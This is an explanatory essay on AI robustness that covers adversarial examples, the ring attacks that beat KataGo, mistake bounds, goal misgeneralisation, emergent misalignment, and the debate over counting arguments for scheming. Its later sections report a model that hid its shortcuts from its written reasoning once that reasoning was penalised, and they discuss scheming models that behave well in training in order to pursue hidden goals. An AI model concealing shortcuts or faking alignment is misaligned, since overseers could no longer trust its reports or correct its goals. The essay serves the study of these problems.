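Random tests seldom find rare errors, but a deliberate search can. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network fail, often so slightly that people don't notice. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) explains that the search uses the same calculus as training. An attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel, rather than to each weight, and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

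Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point lay on. The spheres had many dimensions, the same centre, and radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random test points. But the boundary it had learned still crossed the spheres in places, so it misclassified some points on each sphere.

Some adversarial examples exploit patterns that help to classify pictures. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that one network misclassified them, then trained a second network only on those pictures, labelled with the first network's mistakes. For example, a bird that the first network mistook for a bicycle was labelled "bicycle". The second network still did well on ordinary photographs, so it must have learned from faint patterns that people overlook.

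Adversarial training means adding adversarial examples to a network's training data. Guy Gaziv and colleagues found that after such training, the image changes needed to fool a network often fooled people too, at least when people saw the picture for less than a second. This suggests that adversarial training can make a network's errors more like human ones, though some errors remain.

### Attacks on Go programs

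In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that reliably beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They succeeded even though Go seems a favourable case for avoiding such errors. The rules are exact, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the best programs have practised against an opponent that was trying to win.

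The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead, although its training had used only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. After KataGo was given a hand-written rule against passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the protected version. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until about one move before the capture. The new attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, more than enough search for superhuman play. It still won 72% at 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

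The attackers were poor Go players and lost to human amateurs. They had found a particular kind of position that KataGo misjudged.

People could copy the ring attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned it from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in more than 90% of games. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games with no computer help during play.

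A beginner could not expect the same success as Pelrine, although Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) call Pelrine an amateur in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts Pelrine at about sixth dan, roughly equal to an international master in chess, and says that its readers probably couldn't do the same. *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread, gives a second-hand account of a much weaker player who also reported a success.

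### How the defences fared

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a later version that examined 32 positions per move. But after further training against that version, the attacker won 47% of games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

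In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. In one of those two, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. The table shows the results against ring attacks. The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

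| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer trained by self-play | 65,536 | 78% |

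The rows show that none of the defences removed the weakness, but they cannot be used to rank the defences precisely because each program faced an attacker trained to beat it. The result for the transformer also makes it unlikely that convolutional networks were the cause of the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version searching 512 positions per move, but did worse against deeper search.

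After nine rounds of correction, the defender lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers used in training. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions it won only 4%, so the defence had made attacks harder.

A person who understands the ring attack can defend against all these versions, because the differences between them hardly matter to good play. The networks' corrections carried over to many similar positions, but not to every position that a human player would consider the same.

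Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be responsible for these errors. A program that practises only against itself may never try a strategy that exploits its own misjudgements, so they are not corrected. They think training against a much larger variety of attacks might work, but the computation required is an obstacle. Finding the attacks in their nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

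### When mistakes happen and what they cost

A mistake bound limits how many errors a learner makes, whatever the order of the examples. This seems to offer more than a good average, but Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, explains that it may not be enough, because the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur. If a certain kind of emergency first occurs after ten years, a learner may handle everything correctly until then and make its next mistake in that emergency.

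The guarantee also requires feedback. If people check a random 1% of a learner's decisions, they will catch on average one in every 100 mistakes, so a limit of ten corrected mistakes allows about a thousand in total. If developers stop training the network and release it, the guarantee no longer applies, and the network can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

Christiano gives an example in which feedback continues but rarely reaches the error. Someone asks a learner whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the questioner:

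1. asks the same question about the numbers from 1 to 4,000 and from 4,001 to 8,000;
2. rewards the original answer if it is consistent with the two new ones;
3. picks one of the halves at random and repeats the process, until only a single number is left;
4. checks by hand whether that number is prime.

A learner that never makes an error in this process must have answered the original question correctly. But suppose the learner has one false belief, that 1 is prime. There are 1,007 primes up to 8,000, so the right answer is "odd". The learner counts one too many and answers "even". It also counts one too many in the lower half, where it answers "odd" instead of "even". It correctly answers "odd" for the upper half. Two odd numbers add up to an even number, so the three answers are consistent and the learner receives its reward.

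Only the hand check on the number 1 can expose the mistake, and a random path ends there once in 8,000 times. On average, the learner gives the wrong answer 8,000 times before this check catches it. The false belief has about an 88% chance of remaining after 1,000 rounds of checking. Christiano concludes that a good system would have to direct checks towards the cases most likely to surprise the learner.

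Mistake bounds also treat all errors equally, however much harm they cause. If a chemical plant's control program is guaranteed to make at most 31 mistakes, the guarantee holds even if 30 of them waste a little heat and the other causes an explosion. For errors that are unacceptable even once, the relevant measure is the probability of making any. A program with a one-in-a-million chance of error on each decision has a 63% chance of at least one error in a million independent decisions.

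A network can sometimes learn to avoid an error without causing real damage. Records of past accidents can serve as labelled examples, and a network can cause a plant explosion in a simulator without harming anyone. The network still makes the error, but only during training. This works for dangers that someone has recorded or thought to simulate. KataGo could lose any number of practice games without harm, but its training still didn't prepare it for the ring attack.

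Christiano therefore recommends building systems that can survive a small number of errors, even at the worst possible moments. In the chemical plant, for example, a mechanical valve could release the pressure whatever the control program does. The alternatives are to replace learning from examples or to understand it well enough to control when errors occur, and Christiano considers both much harder.

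### When a correction teaches the wrong thing

Training can remove an error and still teach an unintended rule, because several rules can fit the same correction. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco and colleagues, describes an experiment from the early 2020s using CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The researchers trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the character often ignored it and kept running to the right.

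Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the network kept its skill at the game but used it for the wrong goal. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so training never produced an error that distinguished the two goals. Placing the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, without the network having to see every possible position of the coin.

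A correction can also affect behaviour far outside the task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful or hostile, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

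The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The assistant's code was equally insecure in both cases, so learning to write insecure code can't explain the change by itself. The model seems to have learned something about the assistant's character or intentions, which affected its other answers. Developers normally want a model to generalise from a few thousand examples, but in this case generalisation spread a fault.

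Google's October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking a shortcut or by taking one without mentioning it in its reasoning. Judging the run by the written reasoning alone would therefore have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

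### Do most possible goals mean a bad goal?

If many goals fit the same training data, a network might seem likely to end up with the wrong one. Joe Carlsmith made an argument of this kind in a report on scheming, which means behaving well during training in order to pursue another goal later. A scheming model could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, while a model that does what its developers want needs a fairly specific goal. Because there are more ways to be a schemer, Carlsmith argues, we should expect training to produce one, other things being equal.

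In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would show that networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of conceivable rules has more than 430 million digits. Almost all the rules that fit the 992 problems give wrong answers to most other problems, but the network still generalised to new ones.

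Belrose and Pope reject the assumption that every possibility is equally likely unless there is a reason to think otherwise, because training does not draw at random from all the rules that fit the data. They also doubt that a network stores its goal in a separate place that training could fill with anything. In their view, a goal is a way of describing behaviour, so the behaviour in the training data is the best guide to the goals a model will have. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

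In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such arguments with the creationist claim that a working protein could never arise by chance. Evolution can produce a new protein through small changes to an existing one. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% the same. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and from data that people have produced. Gyges accepts that careless developers could build something dangerous, but denies that the number of possible minds makes this inevitable.

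Gyges makes the same criticism of the proof by van Rooij and colleagues that human-like AI is intractable. The criticism fits that proof less well, because the proof reduces one problem to another rather than counting possibilities. Guerzhoy's objection to the proof's assumptions about human data is more direct.

Critics of Belrose and Pope accept that networks favour simple rules, but argue that the simple rule a network learns may not be the intended one. In CoinRun, for example, "go right" was simple and fitted every training level. Some critics also think a better version of the counting argument still holds. It weights each rule by how readily training would produce it, so simple rules count for more, whereas the original treats all rules as equally likely.

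One reply posted under the essay applies this to scheming. The description of a helpful model would have to include the goal "be helpful", but the description of a schemer can leave the goal open, because a schemer will give the right answers in training whatever it wants. Leaving the goal open makes the description shorter, so a preference for short descriptions need not favour the intended goal.

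In the same reply, the commenter concedes that deception takes extra computation, since a model must keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, and that training may favour rules that need less. The argument also applies only to models that can understand their situation and plan ahead, neither of which the CoinRun network could do. The commenter agrees that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger from models without these abilities.

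Another participant objected that even the weighted version of the argument seems to imply false conclusions. If training rarely produced what developers wanted, image classifiers would not work, and language models would not follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. It uses Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the choice is made. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random.

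The same is true of a "random" goal. The essay's author says in a later comment that counting arguments provide some evidence, but that this evidence gets weaker the further the arguments are from how developers train AI systems. In the comment's example from biology, only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but legs are common among such animals because natural selection favours them. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to build a training process that favours safe goals as strongly.

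The evidence that networks generalise is enough to reject the simple count, which treats all rules that fit the training data as equally likely. But a network may still learn a rule other than the intended one. When two goals lead to different behaviour, as in CoinRun, developers can add training examples that separate them. A model that behaved well in training only to protect another goal would give the intended answer every time, so developers would have no errors to correct and could not detect the other goal from its answers.
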